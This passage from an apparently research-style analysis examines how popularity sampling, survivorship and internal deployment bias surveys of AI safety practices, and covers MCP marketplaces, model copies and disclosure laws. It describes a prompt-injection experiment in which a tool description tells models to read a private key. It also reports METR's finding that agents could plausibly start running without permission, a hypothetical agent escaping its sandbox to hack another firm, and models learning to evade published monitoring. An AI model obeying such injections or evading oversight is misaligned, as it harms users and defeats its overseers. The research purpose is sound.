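These counts don't prove a scrutiny effect, because the same companies also have enormous numbers of users. A chatbot with a thousand times as many users as another would cause many more incidents even if both were equally safe and got equal attention from reporters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many incidents happened with each product, including unreported ones, and how much people used it.

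There is better evidence about how incidents get into the database. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), journalists favour surprising or controversial cases, people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press, and almost all the reports are in English. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it, the report has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. The biases at these filters multiply. If an incident with a famous chatbot were twice as likely as one with an obscure chatbot to pass each filter, it would be 16 times as likely to appear in the database.

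Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it has probably changed over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiar kinds of failure stop being news. It also notes that companies that invest more in detecting misuse of their products find more violations. A company that improves its monitoring could therefore appear to have become more dangerous, while one that does no monitoring has no findings to publish.

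The direction of the bias in these databases is therefore fairly clear, but its size is unknown. A researcher who compared popular and obscure systems by incident counts would probably make the popular ones look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the error caused by using documentation. Counting the articles about each incident wouldn't correct this, since *From Incidents to Insights* found that the number of articles also depends on how much effort submitters put in.

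### Which properties vary with popularity

The next table shows the error a researcher would make by studying only the most popular group in each source and applying the result to every system in that source. Every property is desirable, so a positive error means the researcher would judge the systems too favorably.

| Property | Source | Most popular group | All in the source | Error in points |
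|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card has an evaluation section | Liang and colleagues | 47.0% | 15.4% | +32 |
| Model card has a limitations section | Liang and colleagues | 39.0% | 17.4% | +22 |
| MCP server has no high-severity finding | Kraishan | 92.5% | 88.9% | +4 |
| ClawHub skill has no malicious signs | *Beyond Maliciousness* | 98.0% | 96.4% | +2 |
| skillsmp skill has no malicious signs | *Beyond Maliciousness* | 93.4% | 93.4% | 0 |
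| ClawHub skill has no notable exposure | *Beyond Maliciousness* | 30.4% | 34.4% | −4 |
| MCP server checks every use | *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* | 34.8% | 47.3% | −12 |

The popular groups differ in size, from the top 100 models to the top tenth of MCP servers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. A narrower group of MCP servers might show a larger difference. Even so, both errors for documentation are much larger than any of the errors for flaws, and the errors for flaws vary in sign. A survey of popular systems is likely to exaggerate how much developers in general disclose.

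The evidence for this pattern comes from two studies of model cards and five of flaws. Most of the systems they cover are models, add-ons and customised chatbots that anyone can publish on an open platform. Differences between developers also limit how far the results apply elsewhere. When Wu and colleagues trained their statistical model on one type of contributor, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, its success rate at predicting which of two models had more downloads fell by about 17 percentage points on average. None of the seven studies compares popular and obscure commercial assistants on whether their developers tested them for safety before release, which is the practice most relevant to surveys such as the AI Agent Index.

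## Little-used systems and systems that have disappeared

How much the differences between popular and obscure AI systems matter depends on how many obscure systems there are, how much people use them, and how many disappeared before anyone could study them.

### How concentrated use is

Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. The site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public model repositories in the first seven months of 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own mid-year report, 1.5% of these repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads since they were created.

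That 85.6% is about 2.5 million models, which together have had at most 510 million downloads. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps software compare the meanings of sentences, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

Suppose researchers examined only the top 1.5% of models, about 44,000. If downloads measured use accurately, the study would leave out 0.8% of use. By the cut-off formula, the error for a per-user question could then be at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every model in the study had some safeguard and no other model did. For a per-system question, the study would leave out 98.5% of the population, and the error could be very large.

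No team can examine 44,000 models by hand, and shorter lists cover much less use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes 2,875 models, documented by trained annotators, that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so even a study of that many models would have left out about half of downloads. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models. The identical percentage suggests that one of the model counts is wrong. The 2,875 figure is probably more reliable, because people went through that list model by model.

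According to the spring report, the site had just over 2 million models, and about half of them had fewer than 200 downloads. Even if every model added since then had stayed below 200, the share would have risen only to about two-thirds by the summer. The two reports must have counted differently, so the change from about half to 85.6% doesn't show that the share of little-used models is growing.

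Download counts understate how many users some models in the tail have, because organisations keep their own copies and, as Lambert and Brand point out, people also get open models from other sites, such as ModelScope. The undercount could be large for an individual model. But the tail has so few downloads that uncounted use would have to be extremely common to change the overall pattern.

### Modified copies

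Many little-used models are altered versions of popular ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models, including the parent each uploader had named, to arrange models into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations, 18 of them direct descendants of IBM's original. Of those 18, five are fine-tuned (trained further) and 13 are quantized (stored at lower numerical precision). A survey that picked Granite 3.1 for its popularity would examine only one of the 147 models.

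Laufer and colleagues compared the labels and model cards of related models. Two fine-tuned copies of the same parent were, on average, more alike than a copy and its parent. If copies changed at random, each would stay closer to the parent than to the other copies, so developers seem to be making similar changes independently. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms, and support for many languages tended to narrow to English. Model cards became shorter, and more of them were templates or automatically generated text.

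A shorter card may leave out warnings that the parent's developer wrote. The study compared only the models' descriptions, so it doesn't show whether any copy lost its parent's safeguards. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally, and a user may not be able to tell this from the card. Lost safeguards are a plausible risk in little-used copies, but researchers would need to test how common they are, for example by sending the same dangerous requests to a random sample of these copies and to their parents.

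Copies also split one model family's use across many repositories. By mid-2026, Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire. The Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format. Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop may well be using a copy that Alibaba neither made nor tested.

### What the marketplaces list

Some little-used systems are barely usable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected listings from six marketplaces for MCP servers. It found 16,950 servers and filtered out 8,890 (52.4%) as abandoned or of low value. The other 8,060 servers, plus 341 client programs that connect to servers, make up the study's 8,401 valid projects.

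The filter excluded placeholder repositories, unmodified copies and templates, and projects not updated for 12 months. Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand and judged the filter 93.5% accurate. On MCP.so, 43.4% of servers passed the filter, compared with only 26.4% on MCP Market. A random sample from MCP Market would therefore consist mostly of projects that the researchers consider worthless.

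The researchers report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that was supposed to exclude such projects. The protocol was also less than a year old when they collected the listings in the summer of 2025. Some listings may point to older software, or the dates may be wrong. The finding that about half of the listings are low-value is more credible than the exact rate of abandonment.

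A rejected server could still be a security problem. If its developer has abandoned it but somebody still runs it, nobody will fix a newly discovered flaw. A safety study that used only the 8,060 valid servers would have no data on such cases.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. They were able to analyse about 31,000 entries from four of the registries and found 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities, a rate of 2.7%. The rate ranged from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.4% on mcp.so.

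The scanner was fairly precise, since only four of the 41 flagged servers that Li and Gao checked by hand were false alarms. But it covered only programs in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it couldn't detect tools that a server adds while running, so the true rate could be noticeably higher than 2.7%.

Neither study compares popular and obscure servers. But when flaws are about equally common in both groups, most flawed systems are obscure because most systems are obscure. In the census of the official MCP registry, for example, the most popular tenth of servers contained about 7% of those with high-severity findings.

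Listings can remain dangerous after their servers have disappeared. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links. In 212 cases, the GitHub account had also been deleted, and GitHub lets anyone register a deleted account's name after 90 days. An attacker could take the name, recreate the repository and wait for users to follow the old listing. In another 304 cases, the owner had changed account names, and an attacker could claim the old one. Li and Gao showed that these takeovers were possible, but did not show that any had happened. Researchers who discard dead links as missing data would miss this risk.

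### Whether researchers can ignore the tail

Researchers have good reasons to leave little-used systems out of a survey. Most have almost no users, many are unfinished, and examining them takes time that they could spend on products with millions of users. Little-used products also tend to run on well-known models. Most agents in the AI Agent Index use the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which researchers test heavily. If a small company builds a travel agent on one of these models, existing tests give some idea of what the agent will refuse to do.

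How much little-used systems matter to users depends partly on how safe the popular ones are. In the invented case of 1,000 systems, 26% of use involved untested systems, with popular systems contributing 18 percentage points and little-used ones 8. Little-used systems therefore accounted for almost a third of the use of untested systems, but a tenth of all use.

If use were as concentrated as it is on Hugging Face, little-used systems would matter much less. Suppose they have 0.8% of all use and nobody has tested any of them, while 20% of the use of popular systems is untested. Little-used systems then account for only 4% of untested use. But if developers improve the popular systems until just 1% of their use is untested, that share rises to 45%. Ignoring little-used systems therefore becomes harder to justify as popular ones get safer.

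Use may also be less concentrated among commercial products than among downloadable models. Suppose 20,000 companies each sell an assistant with 500 users. Together the assistants would have ten million users, but none would appear in a list of the top 100. Hugging Face's figures can't show whether this is realistic, because a company can sell access to an assistant without putting anything on the site.

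A system with few users can also do work where a single failure is serious. A model that helps one county decide which emergency calls to answer first might have been downloaded once, while a chatbot that plays a game character might have a million downloads. Ranking them by downloads puts the chatbot first, although an error in the emergency-call model could lead to someone's death.

The argument that products sharing a model will behave alike is easier to test. Li and Gao gave AI applications a malicious tool with hidden instructions in its description. In one version the tool was supposed to add two numbers, but its description told the model to read a private security key from the user's computer first. The researchers ran each attack five times. These are the results for two of the attacks, in three applications that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

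| Application | Attack reveals conversation and other request data | Attack misuses another server's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Windsurf | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Cline | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five attempts are too few to measure the success rates precisely, but the difference between zero successes and five is unlikely to be due to chance. Cline did worst against one attack and best against the other, so a user couldn't have learned which application was safer by testing GPT-4o alone.

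Cursor also had a fault in its own software, separate from the model. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. A small company's agent could have similar faults, or more access to private files than a better-known agent that uses the same model. But the experiment covered only widely used applications, so it doesn't show that obscure software is worse.

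### How survivors mislead

Researchers can choose to examine little-used systems, but when systems have disappeared, they can usually examine only those that remain, which may not be typical.

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on military problems in the United States during the Second World War, studied a well-known example. Engineers deciding where to add armour to aircraft could inspect only those that had returned from missions, and aircraft hit in a vital place often didn't return. If enemy fire strikes all parts about equally, a part with few holes on returning aircraft is probably one where hits are fatal, so it needs armour more than a part with many holes.

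Wald also showed how to estimate the danger of a hit without seeing the lost aircraft. In one of his examples, 400 aircraft set out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. He assumed that aircraft without hits always return, so enemy fire must have hit 80 aircraft, including the 20 that were lost.

Let q be the chance of surviving one hit. The 32 aircraft that returned with one hit then represent 32 ÷ q aircraft in the path of exactly one shot. The 20 with two hits represent 20 ÷ q² in the path of two shots, and so on. Together these must make 80:

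32 ÷ q + 20 ÷ q² + 4 ÷ q³ + 2 ÷ q⁴ + 2 ÷ q⁵ = 80

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit has roughly a 15% chance of bringing an aircraft down. This estimate assumes that every hit is equally dangerous, and it requires a record of how many aircraft set out. Researchers who search for existing AI systems usually have no record of how many systems there were to begin with.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI agents and 200 of them are sandboxed, meaning they run in an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. Each year, 90% of the sandboxed agents and 60% of the others survive, and no new agents appear.

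| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | 200 | 180 | 162 | 146 |
| Not sandboxed | 800 | 480 | 288 | 173 |
| Share sandboxed | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% |

A researcher who examined all 660 surviving agents after one year would report that 27% are sandboxed, seven percentage points above the original share. Repeating the study each year would make it look as if developers were rapidly adopting sandboxes, even though none had changed anything.

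The size of the error depends on the ratio of the two survival rates. At the start there is one sandboxed agent for every four others, a ratio of 0.25. Multiplying by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, gives 0.375 after one year, which means 27% of the surviving agents are sandboxed. If only 45% of sandboxed agents and 30% of the others survived, far more agents would disappear but the result would still be 27%. If 66% of both groups survived, about a third of all agents would disappear without causing any error. If the original rates were reversed, the researcher would find 14%. Knowing how many systems have disappeared therefore isn't enough to determine the size of the error, or even its direction.

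### Repositories that vanished within about a year

Díaz and colleagues had a record similar to Wald's count of departing aircraft. They had selected their GitHub repositories from an existing list, so when they tried to copy them about a year after the list ended, they knew which were missing. Attrition, the share of selected repositories that they could not obtain, was much higher among obscure projects:

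| Stars | Selected | Deleted or private | Existed but not copied | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2,807 | 41 | 34 | 2.7% |
| 10 to 100 | 1,000 | 31 | 4 | 3.5% |
| 1 to 9 | 1,000 | 117 | 1 | 11.8% |
| None | 1,000 | 144 | 0 | 14.4% |

The difference is even larger when only deleted and private repositories count as missing. The rate is 1.5% in the most popular stratum and still 14.4% among repositories with no stars, almost ten times as high. A researcher who searched GitHub for projects without stars in August 2026 would not have known that one in seven had been deleted or made private.

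Among the surviving repositories with no stars, 17.4% had at least one of the practices for managing agents. Díaz and colleagues suspect that the missing repositories were mostly short-lived experiments, which would rarely have had such practices. If so, the true rate is below 17.4%, and the gap between popular and obscure repositories is wider than they reported.

The missing repositories' files are no longer available, so researchers can't check which of the practices those projects had. The original list still has information about each missing repository, such as how many changes agents had proposed. This could show whether the missing projects were one-off experiments, but not whether they contained, say, a file of instructions for agents. Some owners may have made their repositories private because the projects had become valuable. Such projects might have had more of the practices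 than those that stayed public.

Of the 1,000 repositories with no stars, 144 were missing, and about 149 of the surviving 856 had a safety practice. The rate for all 1,000 would be 14.9% if none of the missing repositories had one and 29.3% if all of them did. Under the same two assumptions in every stratum, the overall rate would be between 19% and 32%, compared with the published estimate of 21.7%. The 65.3% rate among the most popular repositories would therefore overstate the overall rate by at least 33 points, even if every missing repository had a safety practice.

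### Servers that vanished within three days

Systems on the open internet can disappear much faster. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone can contact over the internet, using eleven sources such as server directories, code-sharing sites and internet-wide scans. Scans on 15, 18, 21 and 24 July 2026 found 640 different servers that responded correctly. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded three days later.

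Some of these servers may have been offline only briefly, as Padilla mentions developers' laptops losing their connection and test servers that start and stop automatically. The scans may also have been inconsistent. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of servers found rose from 140 to 464, although the list of addresses to check grew by only 13%. The 41.6% shows how quickly a list of servers goes out of date, but it doesn't reliably measure how many shut down for good.

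Padilla found that the most dangerous servers were less likely to disappear than others, although one might expect them to go first as their owners noticed the problem. On 21 July, 41 servers had a critical rating, which Padilla associates with letting strangers run commands on the machine without logging in. Nine of these (22%) were missing three days later, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Servers with a critical rating therefore made up 8.8% of the servers on 21 July but 11.8% of those that remained.

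Here survivorship bias would make the servers look more dangerous than they were, whereas in the invented example it made agents look safer. Padilla suggests that the critical servers last longer because people depend on them for real work. That is plausible, but the audit did not measure usage, so it can't confirm this explanation or show whether little-used servers disappear faster.

Padilla ran security tests on 414 of the 640 servers and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. Some of these 380 required a fixed key or token instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. In the 21 July scan, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credentials.

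The 91.8% figure probably also overstates how rare OAuth is. The 640 servers all had to complete an opening exchange of messages, which excluded any that demanded a login first. Padilla did not test 226 of the 640. Some of these were offline, but others had rejected every request, as a well-protected server might. The share of the 640 without OAuth would be 59% if all 226 used it and 95% if none did.

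The audit still found serious problems, and Padilla filed 68 vulnerability reports. One concerned a document-search server that passed users' text straight into a database command, which could let an attacker read data without authorization. Such flaws are harder to fix when servers disappear, because a server may be gone before its owner receives a warning, and the same faulty code can return at a new address.

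### Systems too new to be popular

Researchers who select systems by popularity can also miss new ones, which have had little time to attract users. Wu and colleagues removed 733,656 Hugging Face models, 27% of the total, because they were less than 180 days old and their numbers of downloads or likes might not yet have been stable. This was sensible in a study of what makes models popular, but a safety survey with the same rule would miss the most recent six months of releases, which a regulator might most want to know about.

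Even without an age limit, a ranking by downloads favours old models. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face by summer 2026 was from that year, and 13 dated from 2022. Some of those 13 may be older. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already on the site. A survey of the top 25 would therefore reveal more about how developers worked around 2022 than about how they work now.

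New companies are hard to find in download figures too. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* compares the adoption of models from developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax to a rounding error. This is probably partly because these companies release mostly very large models, while models with under a billion parameters receive 83% of downloads on Hugging Face. A sample based on downloads might still miss such companies a year later.

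Counting only recent downloads reduces the advantage of age. Suppose an old model has had 100,000 downloads a month for four years, and a new one has had a million a month for two months. The old model leads by 4.8 million to 2 million in total downloads, but the new one gets ten times as many each month. Likes favour newer models more strongly, since the most advanced models get many of their likes in the weeks after release.

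A minimum age solves the problem of unstable counts but worsens survivorship bias. A survey that includes only systems that have existed for six months excludes every system that shut down sooner. It would leave out a chatbot that attracted a million users, gave some of them dangerous advice and shut down after four months.

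## Systems used only inside organisations

A bank's assistant for its own staff may answer thousands of questions a day without appearing in any ranking of AI products. It has no public counts of downloads, stars or searches, and the AI Agent Index excludes such products by rule. Researchers can include more little-used public systems by lowering their popularity threshold or sampling at random, but neither method would find the bank's assistant, because it isn't on any list they could sample from.

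### A zero chance of selection

Reweighting can correct for a small chance of selection. Díaz and colleagues, for example, weighted each selected repository with no stars to represent about 94 such repositories. This method cannot account for systems used only inside organisations, because they have no chance of selection and the sample therefore contains none to reweight.

Researchers can still calculate how far off their estimates could be. Suppose that 30% of all AI systems are internal, and that half of the visible ones have some safety practice. The visible systems with the practice make up 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, of all systems. The overall rate must therefore be between 35%, if no internal system has the practice, and 65% (35% + 30%), if every internal system has it.

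The distance between these bounds always equals the internal share, but the position of the range depends on the visible rate:

| Internal share | 10% of visible systems have the practice | 50% have it | 90% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% to 19% | 45% to 55% | 81% to 91% |
| 30% | 7% to 37% | 35% to 65% | 63% to 93% |
| 50% | 5% to 55% | 25% to 75% | 45% to 95% |

Some of these ranges are still informative. If 30% of systems are internal and only 10% of visible systems have a practice, then most systems lack it, even if every internal system has it. If 50% of visible systems have it, most systems could either have it or lack it, depending on the internal ones.

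Examining more public systems helps only a little. If half of a random sample of 100 public systems have the practice, the rate among all public systems could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, which widens the range for all systems, public and internal, to between 28% and 72%. A sample of 10,000 would narrow it to between 34% and 66%. No sample of public systems, however large, could make the range narrower than 30 percentage points.

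Only information about the internal systems can narrow the bounds on the overall rate. If interviews or inspections suggested that between 20% and 60% of them had the practice, the overall rate would be between 41% and 53%. The calculation also depends on the share of systems that are internal, which nobody knows for AI systems in general. If that share could be anything from 10% to 50%, and there were no evidence on how many internal systems had the practice, the bounds would be 25% and 75%.

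The same arithmetic works for the per-user question if it uses shares of use. There is no useful bound for the worst-case question, because one internal system could be more dangerous than everything on the market.

### How internal use differs at AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced models also use them, often in ways that their customers can't. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how an internal system may have weaker safeguards than a public one, much deeper access to the company's computers, and higher-stakes work, such as helping to build the next model. This account rests partly on observation and partly on argument.

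Developers use models internally before releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) cites developers' own documents for more recent cases, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At any given time, therefore, a developer's best model may be one that outsiders cannot select for study.

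Stix and colleagues go further and argue that companies may come to keep their best systems internal permanently. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work might earn its developer more by speeding up research than by serving customers. Keeping it private would also prevent competitors from using it. This is a forecast based on incentives, and they acknowledge that their evidence for it in April 2025 was thin, consisting mostly of delays before release.

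The claim about weaker safeguards also rests mainly on argument. Safeguards can make a model less useful, employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers, and a failure that stays inside the company does less damage to its reputation. But Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative. Developers do experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, but how much ordinary internal work runs on them is not public.

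Developers do have some internal safeguards. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The paper also reports that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. There was no matching test of Anthropic's public products, so this finding doesn't show that its internal protections were weaker than its public ones.

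Outside scrutiny is the clearest of the three differences. Customers complain about a public chatbot, researchers attack it, journalists write about it and competitors study it, but none of them can do this with a system they can't access. The scrutiny effect, which makes popular systems look worse because more people search them for flaws, is therefore strongest here. An internal system may have no publicly known flaws only because nobody outside the organisation has looked for them.

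One large exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the strongest models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could read the models' unedited reasoning, and the companies gave it private information about how staff used and monitored AI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop.

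METR chose developers and models without regard to downloads, and saw systems that no public survey could include. But selection affected this exercise too. Any company, including one with alarming results, could leave without METR announcing it, up to the point of approving its private information for publication. Those that stayed could remove private details. METR also says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. The four companies may be those with the least to hide, or just those most used to working with METR.

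### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published some information about their internal systems, including uses of AI that a survey of public products would miss.

Pistillo notes that OpenAI set goals of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's research team has used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. A researcher who tested the released version of Codex would not learn how much OpenAI relied on it for this work, or how carefully anyone checked the results.

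The same paper reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. Before releasing the model, the company published test results showing a large improvement in cyber capabilities. Anyone who surveyed only Anthropic's public products at that time would have missed this improvement.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If employees mostly used the model for work that suited it, the gain would be smaller on randomly chosen tasks. Outsiders can't check this, since the tasks and records are internal to Anthropic.

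Some systems may never reach the market. The company Safe Superintelligence plans only one product, an AI far more capable than people, so Stix and colleagues think it very likely that all its earlier systems will stay inside the company. Other developers might hold back a model because they consider it unsafe to release. Researchers who sample only released products would then miss both the model and the developer's caution in withholding it.

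Outsiders may also never hear of accidents with internal agents. Suppose an agent escapes a test environment meant to contain its actions and hacks another company's system. No download count or review of public documentation would reveal this. The system's owner might notice the intrusion but would not necessarily know that an AI agent was responsible. In practice, whether the public finds out depends on the developer detecting the event and deciding to disclose it.

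Voluntary disclosures can't show how often agents escape. A developer that has disclosed no escapes may have had none, failed to notice one, or chosen not to report it. Counting disclosed escapes would penalise the companies that look hardest and publish most.

### What developers must report

New laws give regulators some of the information that researchers lack. Two American state laws impose the most specific duties, and both treat information about internal use as confidential.

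The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a developer of such models has annual revenue above $500 million, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

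New York's RAISE Act is very similar. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds and three-month summaries, but a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

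In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework describes a company's procedures in general terms. Kwon and Casper point out that developers have to submit the detailed reports on individual models, with test results, only when they put a model on the market.

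| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Regular report on internal use | Risk summary, normally every three months | Risk summary, normally every three months | None specific to models that are never released |
| Usual deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
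| Confidentiality | Public-records law doesn't apply to risk summaries or incident reports | Public-records law doesn't apply to risk summaries or incident reports | The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers send |

California and New York both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Both states will also publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Neither law requires the regulator to publish anything from the internal-use summaries. Developers must publish the fuller reports on each model's risks only when they make a model available to someone else.

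An earlier version of California's SB 53 went further, requiring developers to publicly disclose their risk assessments for internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, lists the removal of this requirement among the bill's last amendments. The confidential summaries replaced it.

Even regulators will see only part of what happens. Kwon and Casper note that developers send them summaries without the underlying test data, and that neither state can independently check those summaries. Developers' frameworks must cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Internal systems can also change faster than developers report on them. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the company judges each change too small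 to matter, regulators could have no sign that the system has become much more capable until the next summary.

The incident rules have a high threshold too. In both states, most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that left a test environment and broke into another company's computer without hurting anyone would not automatically qualify as a critical safety incident.

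Some powerful models may fall outside the state laws. The summaries don't have to cover internal use of a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later training, however capable the model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this might require further legislation. Legislators used computing power as a stand-in for danger, much as survey researchers use downloads for importance, and more efficient training makes computing power a less reliable measure of danger. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

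Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. The act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service for its "own use", but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial development shouldn't count as scientific research. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the question has had little time to reach a court.

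None of these rules produces a list of internal systems, which is the most important gap for a survey. New York will require large developers to register, but the registration identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A regulator could therefore know every large developer in the state and still be unable to draw a random sample of their internal systems.

### Arguments for secrecy

The California Legislature explained in the bill that reports on internal use might contain information that could threaten public safety, or hamper the response to an incident, if the reports were public. An attacker who reads how a company monitors its agents, for instance, also learns what the company doesn't monitor.

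Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected even to confidential summaries. In a joint letter quoted in the analysis for lawmakers, they called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They also wanted companies to be able to leave out trade secrets without justifying each redaction. Anthropic, however, supported the bill, including the confidential summaries.

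*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes several more risks of disclosure. Competitors could learn from figures on computing power that a new model is in training months before its release. The same figures could start a race if rivals saw one company moving its computers to automated research and felt they had to follow. A model trained on published descriptions of its own monitoring might learn to avoid it. And companies that must publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them, which would make their disclosures misleading as evidence of safety practice.

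The paper's main answer is to give the public general summaries and send the details to regulators and trusted evaluators through the secure channels that auditors already use. Companies could report computing power as a relative figure and name a new model family after a short delay. The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Kwon and Casper similarly point to the nuclear, pharmaceutical and banking industries, where regulators inspect confidential material without publishing it.

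These answers address companies' concerns about trade secrets better than their concerns about reputation. A company can trust a regulator not to leak its methods and still fear what the regulator will think of them. Readers of a public summary must also rely on someone else's judgement, unless the regulator or evaluator can say publicly whether the summary is accurate. METR's report comes closest to this so far, and companies took part voluntarily.

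Estimating how common a safety practice is would require much less disclosure than critics fear. A regulator could publish the number of internal systems in use across all large developers and the share with, say, human review of important changes, without describing any single system. Because there are only a handful of large developers, it would have to combine the figures carefully so that nobody could trace them to individual companies. The paper gives lower priority to asking developers how many internal deployments they have active at once than to asking what the systems do and how companies monitor them. That order makes sense for judging danger, but a researcher calculating bounds on how common a practice is needs the number of systems first.

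### Agents and AI tools in other organisations

Most organisations that use AI internally, such as hospitals, insurers and tax offices, don't build frontier models. They typically configure someone else's model for their own staff, and the laws on frontier developers don't require reports from them. Researchers can learn about these systems by asking the people who run them or by using records that a government requires its own departments to keep.

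*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach, with a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies based on interviews. It found that 68% of the agents in use carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Researchers could hardly learn either fact from a product page. When an insurance company uses an agent sold as able to work alone for hours, the agent may stop after a few steps and wait for an employee to approve the result.

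If these answers are typical, judging agents by what public products can do would overstate how much freedom organisations give them. But the respondents were volunteers, and developers proud of a careful design may be more willing to discuss it than those who gave an agent too much access. Studying agents in production also creates survivorship bias, because a company that shut its agent down after an accident has no agent to describe. And an answer that people check an agent's work doesn't show how thoroughly they check.

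US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, whether or not anyone outside has heard of them. The combined inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies, which classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Many entries are tools for the agencies' own staff, which no app store or code-sharing site would list. Because the inventory includes tools however few people use them, a researcher could draw a random sample from it and ask what testing each use went through.

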